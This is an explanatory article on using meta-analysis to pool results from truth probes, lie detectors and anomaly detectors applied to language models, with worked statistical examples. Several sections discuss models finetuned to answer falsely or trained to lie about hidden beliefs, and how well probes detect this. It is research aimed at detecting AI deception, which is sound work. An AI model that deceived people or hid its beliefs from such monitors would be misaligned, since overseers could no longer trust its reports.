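# Pooling interpretability results across tasks and models with meta-analysis

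## Probes, anomaly detectors and the idea of pooling results

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside AI models. Some of this research examines a language model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer while processing a text. Researchers train simple classifiers, called probes, on these activations to learn whether a model holds information that its answers omit or contradict. They also build anomaly detectors, which flag inputs that the model handles unusually. Both tools work almost perfectly on some datasets and hardly better than guessing on others, and the method of averaging results differs from paper to paper.

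Meta-analysis is a set of statistical methods for combining the results of separate studies. Medical researchers use it to judge a treatment from many trials. It gives an average effect and the uncertainty of that average, and it can estimate how much the true effect varies between settings. For probes and anomaly detectors, it would estimate how well a tool works on average and how badly it might do on an untested task.

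### Eliciting latent knowledge

Much of this work goes back to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows when people cannot trust or check its output. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), sets out the problem with the example of an AI system that runs the machinery of a vault holding a diamond. The system chooses its actions by predicting what a security camera will show afterwards. Some actions keep the diamond safe. Others let a thief swap in a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video looks equally good. Yet a model that predicts the video accurately must somehow represent the tampering, because the tampering produces the picture. Saying that the model "knows" about the tampering need only mean that it represents it.

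One could train a second component, a "reporter", on questions that people can answer with confidence, and hope that it stays honest on questions they cannot answer. Christiano and colleagues explain how this could go wrong. One possible reporter translates what the model has computed into human terms. Another predicts what a human would conclude from watching the video. Both give the same answers on easy questions, so their training error is the same and cannot be used to choose between them. Their answers differ only where the video would fool the human, which is where someone would need the reporter. An experiment on ELK therefore tests generalisation. Researchers train a method where they can trust the answers and test it where the model's output is wrong.

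### Probes and anomaly detectors

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that takes a model's activations as input and predicts a property such as truth. A difference-in-means probe uses the difference between the average activations of two classes as its weights. Suppose a model produced only two activation values for each statement (real models produce thousands), and that these averaged (3, 1) over true statements and (1, 2) over false ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the weights (2, −1). A new statement with activations (2.5, 1) then scores 2 × 2.5 − 1 × 1 = 4, and one with activations (1, 3) scores −1, so the probe rates the first as more likely to be true. Logistic regression, another common choice, also computes a weighted sum, but uses the weights that best predict the labels in the training data.

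Mechanistic anomaly detection has the more modest aim of flagging inputs on which a model's internal activity differs from its activity on trusted inputs. It does not try to read off the right answer. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) explains the idea with the vault example. The method starts from cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it is really there, finds the normal reason for its appearance, and checks whether that reason also accounts for each new case. If a robber replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same but the reason for it changes. An input that looks odd is not necessarily an anomaly in this sense, because the model may process it in the ordinary way.

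ARC hoped to make "reason" precise with a formal theory of explanation. The experiments so far mostly use something cruder, a statistical distance from the trusted inputs. The usual one is the Mahalanobis distance,

√((x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)),

where x holds the features of a new input, m is their mean over the trusted inputs and S is their covariance matrix. In effect it counts standard deviations and allows for correlation between the features. Say that one feature averages 5 on trusted inputs with a standard deviation of 1, that another averages 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that the two are uncorrelated. An input at (8, 0) lies three standard deviations out on the first feature and none on the second, so its distance is 3. An input at (6, 0.5) looks closer, but it lies one standard deviation out on the first feature and five on the second. Its distance is √(1 + 25), or about 5.1,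 and the detector ranks it as the more anomalous of the two.

Probes and anomaly detectors both output a score, and most papers grade the scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a detector gives two dishonest answers scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and three honest ones 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The dishonest answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a dishonest and an honest answer (the exception is 0.6 and 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A value well below 0.5 means the detector tends to score negative examples above positive ones.

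### Two experiments on quirky models

To test ELK methods, researchers need a model that gives wrong answers to questions whose right answers they know. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues made such models for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) by finetuning existing language models, which means training them a little further. A quirky model answers correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and by a faulty rule when the name is "Bob". In the addition dataset, Bob's rule accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. Given 47 + 25 = 82, the model should answer "False" for Alice and "True" for Bob. In a dataset of sentence pairs, the model must tell whether one sentence implies or contradicts the other, and Bob's rule relies on whether words such as "not" and "never" appear. The team used faulty rules instead of flipping labels at random because they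 wanted mistakes that someone might plausibly make.

They built 12 datasets of yes-or-no questions. Five cover arithmetic, and the rest cover cities, book authorship, school science, the sentiment of reviews and the sentence pairs just mentioned. They then finetuned eight base models on each dataset separately, which gave 96 quirky models. The base models were six sizes of Pythia, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, along with Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B.

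In the main experiment, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's easy examples, the easiest quarter of each dataset, and tested them on Bob's hard examples, the hardest quarter. During training, the correct answer and the model's upcoming output are the same, so a probe could learn to track either. In Bob's contexts the two differ. Probes on middle layers tended to keep tracking the correct answer, whereas probes on later layers sometimes tracked the model's output even when it was wrong. The team chose a layer without looking at the test results, by taking the earliest one whose AUROC on examples like those used in training was close to the best of any layer.

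The best of seven probing methods was logistic regression on contrast pairs, in which the model reads each question once with the true answer token attached and once with the false one. Its average AUROC on Bob's hard questions was 0.79. A probe trained on Bob's own labels scored 0.53 against the truth, and a probe trained on correct labels scored 0.87 on Alice's hard questions. The paper's headline result is that the best method recovered 75% of the gap between these two scores, where the percentage is a ratio of differences in AUROC. The other six methods recovered between 54% and 72%. The two lowest-scoring methods are largely unsupervised and look for a direction in the activations on which a statement and its negation get opposite values.

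For anomaly detection, the same team combined a probe's outputs from every layer into one list of features per example. They fitted a normal distribution to these features on Alice's easy examples, then used the Mahalanobis distance to tell Bob's hard examples from Alice's hard examples. The average AUROC was about 0.95 for the best versions and 0.90 for the weakest. Mallen and colleagues chose AUROC because it doesn't require an arbitrary threshold for flagging anomalies. Anyone using such a detector in practice would have to set a threshold from easy examples alone.

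Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that the names made this task too easy. A detector trained only on "Alice" prompts could do well just by detecting that the name "Alice" was missing. They replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones, and kept the names in the test prompts out of the detector's trusted data. On Mistral 7B, with everything else held fixed, the extra names made detection worse or no better on every dataset except modular addition, and in many cases much worse.

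Johnston and colleagues finetuned two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, the second of which Mallen and colleagues had also used. Their detectors used raw activations, estimates of how strongly each part of the network influences the answer, or features from a sparse autoencoder (a second network that breaks activations down into many components, few of them active at once). When the detectors learned only from trusted data, the best average AUROC was 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. Adding unlabelled test data raised the best averages to 0.94 and 0.79. One method, which reworded the question and measured how far the answer shifted, scored 0.51. The detectors mostly did well on arithmetic but had mixed results on other subjects, and Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector was effective across all models and tasks.

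The second paper's averages of 0.85 and 0.76 are lower than the first paper's 0.95, and the comparison on Mistral shows that the names had helped. But the features, one of the models and the set of usable datasets also changed. The averages alone are not enough to tell how much each change contributed, or to conclude that the earlier result did not hold up.

### What a plain average leaves out

The 0.95 is an unweighted mean over 11 datasets. (The twelfth, on city populations, dropped out because its easy questions all had the same answer.) For one of the best versions, the detector built on linear discriminant analysis, eight of the eleven scores are above 0.99, and the other three are 0.79, 0.83 and 0.88. No dataset scored close to 0.95, so it would probably be a poor prediction of the score on a new dataset. Mallen and colleagues point out that the three low scores come from datasets on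 which the finetuned models behaved much the same for Bob as for Alice, which is a useful hint, not visible in the average, about when the detector fails.

Later work on deception probes has added many more results but no common way to combine them. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tests linear probes on ten deception datasets and selects the best probe by its average performance on small samples from three of them. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) instead tests eight earlier probes on one new dataset. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trains probes on one dataset and tests them on another, and reports that many lie-detector probes fail on a new kind of honesty test. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes a similar weakness in an earlier benchmark, where detection methods often failed to carry over from one type of lie to another.

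Searches in late 2026 found no formal meta-analysis of published results on ELK or on deception probes, and one arXiv search for a meta-analysis of such probes returned only single studies. In *Distilling Information from a Flood*, Henderson and Brunskill (2018) had already urged machine learning researchers to take up meta-analysis. They noted that the field is in some ways well suited to it, since many papers test the same baseline methods on different datasets. They also saw an obstacle in the incentives, because conferences and journals reward new methods over the careful synthesis of old results.

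### Common effects and random effects

Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, describe the basic procedure in a chapter of the handbook of Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. The analyst first computes the same statistic, the effect size, for every study, along with its standard error. For probes, the unit would be a result: one score from one method on one model and one dataset. The analyst then takes a weighted average,

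Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where yᵢ is the effect size of result i and wᵢ its weight. Equal weights give back the plain mean. The standard choice is the inverse-variance weight, wᵢ = 1/sᵢ², where sᵢ is the standard error. A result from a large test set has a small standard error and so counts for more, and these weights make the pooled estimate as precise as it can be.

That last property depends on an assumption. In the common-effect model every result measures the same true value μ, and results differ only because each test set is a finite sample:

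yᵢ = μ + eᵢ.

Here eᵢ is the sampling error, with standard deviation sᵢ. Many textbooks call this the fixed-effect model. *Fixed-Effects and Random-Effects Models in Meta-Analysis*, part of the documentation for the widely used software package metafor, mostly uses "equal-effects" instead, because that name makes the assumption explicit.

For probes the assumption is hard to believe. Nothing suggests that detecting a false sum and detecting a false claim about a novelist are equally difficult. The random-effects model drops it and gives each task its own true effect:

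yᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ.

The new term uᵢ is the difference between the true effect on task i and the average μ. Analysts usually assume that these differences follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ (tau). They estimate τ from the data, along with μ. *Identifying systematic heterogeneity patterns in genetic association meta-analysis studies* uses the same equation for genetic data. Testing more examples of one task reveals little about the others, and the new weights, 1/(τ² + sᵢ²), keep a very large test set on one task from dominating the average when the true effects differ.

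To see how much the choice matters, suppose that a probe has an AUROC of 0.95 on task A, 0.80 on task B and 0.65 on task C, with standard errors of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, and that τ is 0.15.

| | AUROC | 95% confidence interval | Weight, common-effect | Weight, random-effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 0.95 | 0.93 to 0.97 | 76% | 34% |
| Task B | 0.80 | 0.76 to 0.84 | 19% | 34% |
| Task C | 0.65 | 0.57 to 0.73 | 5% | 32% |
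| Pooled, common-effect | 0.91 | 0.89 to 0.92 | | |
| Pooled, random-effects | 0.80 | 0.63 to 0.98 | | |

The common-effect estimate is precise but doesn't describe any task in the table, because its interval contains none of the three scores. Deeks and colleagues warn that when true effects vary, the pooled value may not hold in any actual population. The random-effects interval is far wider because three tasks are a small sample of all the tasks someone might care about, and with only three results, even that width is a rough guess.

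The random-effects average is almost the same as the plain mean of the three scores, which is also 0.80. This will often happen with probes. Mallen and colleagues tested on up to 1,000 examples per dataset, so sampling error is usually small compared with the differences between datasets, and the random-effects weights are nearly equal. The unweighted averages at the foot of most tables of probe results may therefore be reasonable estimates of μ. Those tables generally lack an estimate of τ and a standard error that treats the datasets as a sample.

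### Reading a forest plot

Meta-analysts usually present their results in a forest plot, which shows the table above as a graph. Each result has its own row, where a square marks the estimate and a horizontal line through it spans the confidence interval. The square's area is proportional to the result's weight, so the results that most affect the average stand out. A diamond at the bottom marks the pooled estimate, and its width spans the confidence interval for the mean.

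With AUROC on the horizontal axis, a vertical line at 0.5 would mark chance. In a plot of the invented example, all three blocks would lie to the right of that line, and the horizontal lines showing their intervals would not overlap. The lack of overlap is the more important feature, because when the intervals are short and far apart, sampling error cannot account for the differences between the results, and the common-effect model does not fit.

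The diamond is also the easiest part of the plot to misread. Deeks and colleagues stress that the confidence interval from a random-effects analysis shows only how precisely the mean is estimated. With hundreds of results on many tasks, the diamond could be very narrow even if results on individual tasks ranged from very poor to perfect. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, also distinguish between conclusions about the mean and about the whole distribution of effects, and suggest that random-effects analyses as usually done often fail to provide the key results.

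The mean may be enough for someone who wants to know whether probing works at all. But a developer who plans to rely on a detector for a new model needs the distribution, because that model and its tasks will be another draw from it. In the invented example, with an average of 0.80 and a τ of 0.15, the probe could be nearly perfect on the next task or barely better than chance. A meta-analysis should therefore use the published results to predict performance on the next task or model.

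## Deciding which results answer the same question

A prediction for the next task depends on which earlier results are pooled. Published AUROCs for probes measure different things, even when papers describe them in the same words, so anyone planning a meta-analysis has to state a question first and then decide which results answer it.

### The estimand

A study's estimand is the quantity it sets out to estimate. *What Is Your Estimand?* (Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart, 2021) argues that researchers should define it precisely and independently of any statistical model. "The AUROC of probes" is too vague because it doesn't specify what the probes distinguish, in which contexts, or for which models. A usable estimand might be how well probes trained on correct answers separate true from false statements when the model's own answer is wrong, measured by average AUROC across open-weight models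 above a certain size.

Drug trials have a standard form for such definitions. *Incorporating estimands into meta-analyses of clinical trials* (Remiro-Azócar, Polavieja and colleagues, 2025) explains that international guidelines define an estimand by five attributes: the population, the treatments, the outcome for each patient, the statistic that summarises the outcomes, and the way of handling later events that change what an outcome means. In some cancer trials, for example, patients in the control group may switch to the new drug once their disease gets worse. One analysis compares the original groups, including the patients who switched, while another estimates what would have happened if nobody had switched. Both estimate the drug's effect on survival, but they answer different questions.

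In *Estimands and Their Implications for Evidence Synthesis for Oncology*, Metcalfe, Remiro-Azócar and colleagues (2024) simulated meta-analyses that mix the two effects. They ran 10,000 meta-analyses for each of 12 scenarios. Each meta-analysis pooled eight trials of 250 to 350 patients, with about half or three quarters of the control patients switching treatment. The mixed averages estimated neither effect, and a random-effects model did not fix the problem. The same researchers had reviewed cancer meta-analyses in the Cochrane Library and found none that allowed for the difference.

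Two probe scores from Mallen and colleagues illustrate this. A probe trained on correct labels scored 0.87 on Alice's hard questions, and the best probe that had to transfer to Bob's scored 0.79. A pool with three results of 0.87 and one of 0.79 averages 0.85, while a pool with one of 0.87 and three of 0.79 averages 0.81. The averages differ only because researchers ran each experiment a different number of times. A random-effects model would add the gap between the two experiments to τ, as if it were ordinary variation between tasks.

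For language models, the population is especially hard to define. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that researchers study particular models, each with its own architecture, starting weights and training data, and that nobody has settled what a representative sample of language models would be. Trott examined nine training runs for each of four sizes of Pythia. Attention heads that draw information from the previous token appeared at about the same stage of training in every run, but their position in the network varied considerably more. So one property of a mechanism may carry over to other models while another does not. Researchers pooling probe results can at least list the models they include and limit their conclusions to similar models.

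### Five claims about truth and deception

Papers on probes use the words "truth" and "deception" for at least five claims, and each calls for a different experiment.

| Claim | Experiment that tests it |
|---|---|
| A label such as "true" is linearly decodable | Train and test a linear probe on examples of the same kind |
| The probe transfers to new topics | Train on some topics and test on others |
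| The probe transfers to untruthful contexts | Train where the model answers correctly and test where it does not |
| The probe detects intent to deceive | Test on attempts to mislead, alongside honest mistakes and other falsehoods |
| The model uses the decoded information | Change the activations and see whether the output changes |

Linear decodability is the easiest property to show, and it doesn't imply the others. The wording of the input may give the label away, and probes can score well even on networks with random weights. A probe that transfers from cities to arithmetic has passed a harder test, but it may still be tracking the model's upcoming answer. Only questions where that answer differs from the label can reveal this, so a result on such questions and a result on a new topic are not interchangeable.

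Detecting intent is yet another question. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. A model can state a falsehood without any such attempt, because it is mistaken, is writing fiction or has learned a reflex. A quirky model may well have learned a reflex, since it follows Bob's rule because the name "Bob" is in the prompt. A probe could therefore identify every false answer in Bob's contexts and still be useless for detecting intent.

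Whether the model uses the information matters only for some purposes. Someone monitoring a model needs a probe that gives the right warning, and it matters little whether the model relies on the same direction in its activations. But a researcher explaining how the model arrives at its answers has to know whether it does, and that can't be established from probe scores without an intervention.

### Comparing two papers part by part

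*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025, revised 2026), a position paper, offers a more formal way to compare results. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. The paper argues that interpretability has similar problems and that researchers should treat their findings as statistical estimates.

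In this framework an interpretability task has three parts. The queries are the questions about the model that an explanation should answer, along with how often each comes up. The admissible explanations are the forms an answer may take, such as linear probes or small subnetworks. The error measure grades the answers. Together they define the error of an explanation e,

L(e) = average over queries q of D(a(q), e(q)),

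where a(q) is the correct answer to query q, e(q) is the answer that the explanation gives, and D is the error measure. For a typical probe, a query asks for the label that goes with some activations, the admissible explanations are linear functions, and D is a classification loss. A study that looks for a circuit, the part of a network responsible for some behaviour, makes other choices. It asks what the network outputs when researchers disable everything outside the circuit, and measures how far that output departs from the original.

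Once researchers have fixed all three parts, the best explanation no longer depends on their preferences, though several may do equally well. In ARC's vault example, two reporters agree on every easy question. The paper also describes a separate error, in which the estimand doesn't match the claim. Its example is reporting that a concept is linearly decodable as evidence that the network computes it.

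*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests that meta-analysis could combine studies while accounting for differences in their queries and explanations, but it gives no rule for when to pool. The three parts still make a practical checklist. For example, it could be applied to the best truth probe from Mallen and colleagues and the Apollo probe, a lie detector that Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested at the UK's AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?*

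| | Mallen and colleagues | Cooney and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Is this answer correct? | Is the model lying in this reply? |
| Admissible explanations | Logistic regression on contrast pairs, at one layer | The best of three types of classifier, one of them a small neural network, at one layer |
| Error measure | AUROC | AUROC, balanced accuracy and detection rate |

Both papers report AUROC, so the error measure doesn't prevent pooling. The classifiers differ, but an analyst could record their type and check whether it matters. The results can't be averaged together because their queries differ. If a model sincerely believes something false and says so, a good truth probe should mark the statement as false, but a good lie detector should not flag it. The anomaly detection results of Mallen and colleagues and of Johnston and colleagues are a better match. Both measure how well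 a method can tell whether a prompt belongs to a Bob-like character or an Alice-like one, and both use AUROC. The names and the features differ, but an analyst can record those too.

Two results can address the same query but measure error differently. The original paper on the Apollo probe reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless ones. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, which set the threshold using the scores of single tokens instead of the average score for each reply. When they set the threshold as the paper described, the detection rate on one dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. A meta-analyst therefore can't assume that two detection rates "at 1% false positives" are comparable without checking how each team chose its threshold.

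### A large review that could not pool its results

*The Grammar of Transformers* shows how hard it is to decide which results answer the same question in a field with far more data. In this systematic review, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) collected research on syntactic knowledge in transformer language models. They found 636 candidate articles, kept 337 and recorded 1,015 results, describing each study by 26 variables such as the model, the language, the grammatical phenomenon and the method. Some studies trained probes, some intervened on the network, and others only looked at outputs.

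The team had hoped to work out from the whole database how such models process syntax, but this was unrealistic because the studies' concepts and methods varied so much. Researchers disagreed on what counts as syntax. For instance, some classed negation under reasoning and others did not. The studies also left out many details that a synthesis would need.

Graichen and colleagues resorted to a single benchmark, BLiMP, which pairs a grammatical sentence with a slightly altered ungrammatical one and tests whether the model assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. The English scores they gathered from 25 papers averaged 72%, where guessing would give 50%. Eleven of the papers also gave scores for separate phenomena. Median scores were above 85% for agreement but below 75% for most phenomena that also involve meaning, such as quantifiers.

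Using the BLiMP benchmark made the results in a review of interpretability research comparable, but it also changed the question they answered. BLiMP measures behaviour, so the review's quantitative synthesis provided no evidence about what models represent internally. The review stresses that decoding a linguistic feature doesn't show that a model uses it, and that strong behaviour alone doesn't prove competence.

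The literature on deception probes is much smaller and could run into the same difficulty. One response is to pool only papers that share a benchmark, as this review did, but that fixes the dataset, so the pooled results contain no information about how performance varies between datasets. It seems better to fix the type of query and let the datasets vary.

### Uncertain labels in deception datasets

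Even papers that ask the same question may check their detectors against answers of different quality. The statement 47 + 25 = 82 is clearly false, but it is often uncertain whether a model is trying to deceive someone. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

They see three main difficulties. The behaviour may be a conditioned response, like an opossum playing dead. Ruling this out would require showing that the model changes its behaviour when its audience's beliefs change. The model may also be playing a role. One prompt in MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether a facility is secure after a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that all the documents were safe, and also described its own rigid posture and steady gaze, as a novelist might.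 MASK's procedure would label this reply dishonest, but it's doubtful that the model was trying to fool anyone.

The third difficulty is that a prompt can change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get the model to say otherwise. They take this as a sign that the prompt had changed the model's belief about itself, in which case its claim to be Qwen would not be a lie. But on MASK prompts, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always brought back its usual identity.

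Labels taken from a model's written reasoning avoid some of these doubts, since a model that writes out a plan to mislead is easy to classify. But these labels are biased toward honesty, because any deception the model does not write down counts as honest. Researchers can instead look for statements the model believes are false, whatever its purpose. Such statements are easier to elicit, but identifying them still requires knowing what the model believes. Definitions of lying also differ. Cooney and colleagues call a statement a lie only if the model knows it is false in the context where it makes the statement, whereas some earlier work required only that the model hold the contrary belief in some context.

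Label errors affect the measured AUROC in a way that one can work out. Suppose that a fraction a of the examples labelled deceptive are really honest and a fraction b of those labelled honest are really deceptive. Suppose also that the detector scores mislabelled examples like others of their true class. If A is the AUROC that perfect labels would give, the measured value is

0.5 + (1 − a − b)(A − 0.5).

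If a detector has a true AUROC of 0.95 and all the honest labels are right, it will score 0.93 when 5% of the deceptive labels are wrong and 0.77 when 40% are wrong, although it works equally well in both cases. A larger test set would not help, because it reduces only sampling error, which is all the standard error covers. Wrong labels can also raise the score. If a dataset labels role-play as deception, a detector that responds to role-play will look better than it is. In a meta-analysis, these labelling errors would appear as heterogeneity between tasks.

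Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models with public weights that had been trained to lie, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. For example, a model trained to deny knowing the user's gender might have learned only the denial. The team therefore trained 13 models that mention the hidden belief in their reasoning, and gave some of them new tasks in which the belief would matter, such as translating into French a sentence whose verb form depends on the speaker's gender. Their gender models used the intended gender in 60% of cases on one base model and 78% on the other.

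On the 13 new models, the Apollo probe had a median AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.91 when the same base models lied because a prompt told them to. The kind of lie may matter as much as how the model came to tell it, because the probe also did poorly when a prompt, rather than training, produced the gender behaviour. The only detector that did well on the trained models was another language model that read their reasoning. It had an advantage because the team had kept only examples where the reasoning revealed the belief. A meta-analysis should therefore record how each dataset's makers induced the lies and how they checked the model's beliefs.

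### Apples and oranges

Someone who wants to know how well truth probes work in general has to include many topics and models, and would learn little from a pool limited to false sums on Mistral 7B. Critics of meta-analysis have long complained that it mixes apples and oranges, averaging studies so different that the average means nothing. The usual reply is that different studies can be pooled when the question is broad enough to cover them all.

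Remiro-Azócar and colleagues favour precise questions, partly because such questions reduce unexplained variation, but they warn that very narrow ones leave few trials to combine. This is a serious concern for probes, which have few independent datasets to begin with. An analyst who required the same layer, classifier and dataset would often be left with a single paper.

The reply holds only if the analysis models the variation. A random-effects model does this when a reader would regard the tasks as examples of one kind, such as false statements about cities and false statements about novels. It can't do this for a mix of decodability and detection of intent, because no one will ever face a task drawn at random from those two. The simulations by Metcalfe and colleagues are consistent with this.

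For differences of that sort, the analyst can run separate analyses or record the difference as a moderator (a feature that may explain why effects vary) and report an estimate for each of its values. Remiro-Azócar and colleagues similarly use trials of two diabetes drugs, semaglutide and dulaglutide, to estimate the comparison under two definitions. One includes the effects of stopping treatment or taking rescue medication, and the other covers what would have happened without those events. Readers can then see how much of any difference comes from the definition.

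### An example of an eligibility rule

Even with a clear question and a single paper, the analyst has to decide which datasets qualify. In an appendix, Johnston and colleagues give the average AUROC of their anomaly detectors on ten datasets. For Llama 3.1 8B, the five arithmetic datasets score between 0.89 and 0.97, and the other five score between 0.42 and 0.53. The unweighted mean of all ten is 0.71.

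On some of these datasets, however, the finetuning did not work. Llama never learned to treat Alice-like and Bob-like prompts differently, so there was no difference in behaviour for an anomaly detector to find. Johnston and colleagues name three such datasets: NLI (pairs of sentences), SciQ (school science) and Hemisphere (the location of cities). Without them, the mean is 0.80.

The paper is inconsistent about this. Its account of the finetuning lists SciQ, Hemisphere and a dataset on authors, but leaves out NLI. The authors dataset is not in the table, so this list would exclude only two of the ten datasets. The paper also states that the results exclude the failed combinations, yet the table includes them. A further rule might exclude Population, where the correct answer was always "true" in the easy examples from Alice and never in the hard ones. Johnston and colleagues kept it to test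 how well the detectors worked under such a shift.

| Datasets included for Llama | Number | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All in the table | 10 | 0.71 |
| Without SciQ and Hemisphere | 8 | 0.77 |
| Without NLI, SciQ and Hemisphere | 7 | 0.80 |
| Without NLI, SciQ, Hemisphere and Population | 6 | 0.86 |

The means of 0.71 and 0.80 estimate different quantities, as do the two analyses of cancer trials with switching. The mean of 0.71 estimates how well detectors do on models that someone tried to make quirky, whether or not the attempt succeeded. The mean of 0.80 applies only to models that did become quirky, so it is more relevant to whether detectors can find anomalous behaviour.

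An analyst who has already seen the scores could justify almost any figure in the table, so the rule for including results should be set beforehand and should not depend on the scores. The paper contains a suitable measure of how quirky a model is. The team put the same question to the model under both kinds of name and compared how well it predicted each character's answers. A value of zero or below means that, on average, the names did not shift the model towards the right character. An analyst could require a positive value on the test questions and apply this rule to every model and dataset.

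Such a rule will not always remove low scores. Llama did learn the quirk on the sentiment dataset, where the average AUROC was only 0.53, so that result stays in as a failure of the detectors. On Mistral, modular addition is listed as a finetuning failure, yet the detectors averaged 0.88 there. Perhaps the detectors were picking up the names rather than the behaviour. Excluding that dataset lowers Mistral's mean from 0.80 to 0.79.

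## Choosing an effect size and its standard error

A meta-analysis needs an effect size and a standard error for each included result. Papers on probes report accuracy, AUROC, detection rates and several kinds of improvement over a baseline. An analyst can rarely convert one of these into another without the scores of individual examples, so the choice of scale affects which papers can be included.

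| Scale | What it measures | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of examples classified correctly at one threshold | Comparability between datasets with different thresholds or class balance |
| AUROC | Chance of ranking a positive example above a negative one | Information about thresholds; differences near 1 look small |
| Logit AUROC | Log odds of a correct ranking | Easy interpretation; a perfect score has no finite value |
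| Detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate | Share of positives caught while flagging, say, 1% of negatives | Precision, and performance at other thresholds |
| Gain over a baseline | Improvement on a reference method | The absolute level; comparability when baselines differ |
| Share of a gap recovered | Position between a floor and a ceiling | Stability when the gap is small |

### Accuracy, AUROC and detection rates

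Accuracy depends on the threshold as well as on how well the scores separate the classes. Suppose a probe trained on statements about cities gives every true statement about novelists a higher score than every false one, but all the scores lie above the threshold that worked for cities. On a balanced test set, its accuracy is 50% and its AUROC is 1. Accuracy also depends on class balance. If 90% of replies are honest, a detector that never flags anything is 90% accurate. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the two classes, corrects for class imbalance but still depends on the threshold.

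AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it avoids both problems. But for the same reason, a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that anyone could find a good threshold. Detectors with equal AUROCs can also differ greatly at the low false-positive rates that monitoring requires. Suppose scores follow normal distributions and the AUROC is 0.80. If the scores of deceptive and honest replies have the same standard deviation, a threshold that flags 1% of honest replies will catch 13% of deceptive ones. If the deceptive scores have twice the standard deviation of the honest ones, the same threshold will catch 41%.

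A developer might therefore prefer to pool detection rates, but they are hard to estimate. With 500 honest replies, a 1% threshold depends on the five highest scores, and five false alarms in 500 are compatible with a true rate of about 0.3% to 2.3%. Over that range, the detection rate in the example with equal spreads goes from 6% to 21%. Papers also set their thresholds in different ways, as the dispute over the Apollo probe showed. AUROC seems a better main outcome for a first meta-analysis, because most papers report it and an analyst can usually work out its standard error. Where enough papers use the same false-positive rate, the analyst can pool their detection rates in a second analysis.

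### The case for the logit scale

Medical researchers have long pooled AUROCs, which they call C-statistics (the C stands for concordance). Their usual question is how well a model that predicts, say, heart disease works in different hospitals. Debray, Damen and colleagues (2017), in *A framework for meta-analysis of prediction model studies*, advise converting each value to the logit scale before pooling:

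logit(A) = ln(A / (1 − A)).

On the logit scale, an AUROC of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.80 becomes 1.39, 0.95 becomes 2.94 and 0.99 becomes 4.60. Values below 0.5 become negative. The scale spreads out scores near 1, where a small rise in AUROC can be a large improvement. Going from 0.95 to 0.99 removes four fifths of the ranking errors and adds 1.65 on the logit scale, while an equal rise from 0.55 to 0.59 removes less than a tenth of them and adds 0.16.

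The main argument for the logit is that the normal distribution in a random-effects model has no upper limit, whereas AUROC can't exceed 1. In the invented example with three tasks, where the average was 0.80 and τ was 0.15, the model implies that about 9% of tasks have a true AUROC above 1. The logit avoids this because every value on its scale converts back to an AUROC between 0 and 1.

Snell, Ensor and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies*, used simulations to find the scale on which a model's performance across studies is closest to normally distributed. They tested a simple model that predicts deep vein thrombosis from age in 1,000 simulated studies of 500,000 patients each. With studies this large, almost all the variation between them is real rather than sampling error. When the effect of age varied between studies, the C-statistics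 were skewed. The skew was worst where the average was around 0.9, because a score that high can fall much further than it can rise. Taking logarithms didn't help, and an arcsine transformation helped somewhat. The logit removed much of the skew, though some remained when age was a strong predictor or its effect varied a lot.

The same team then pooled real results for QRISK2, a model of cardiovascular risk, from 25 general practices. The average C-statistic was nearly the same on both scales. They expected the C-statistic in a new practice to fall between 0.69 and 0.97 on the original scale, and between 0.67 and 0.92 on the logit scale. Either scale is probably fine for estimating the average, but the choice matters for predicting how well a tool will do somewhere new.

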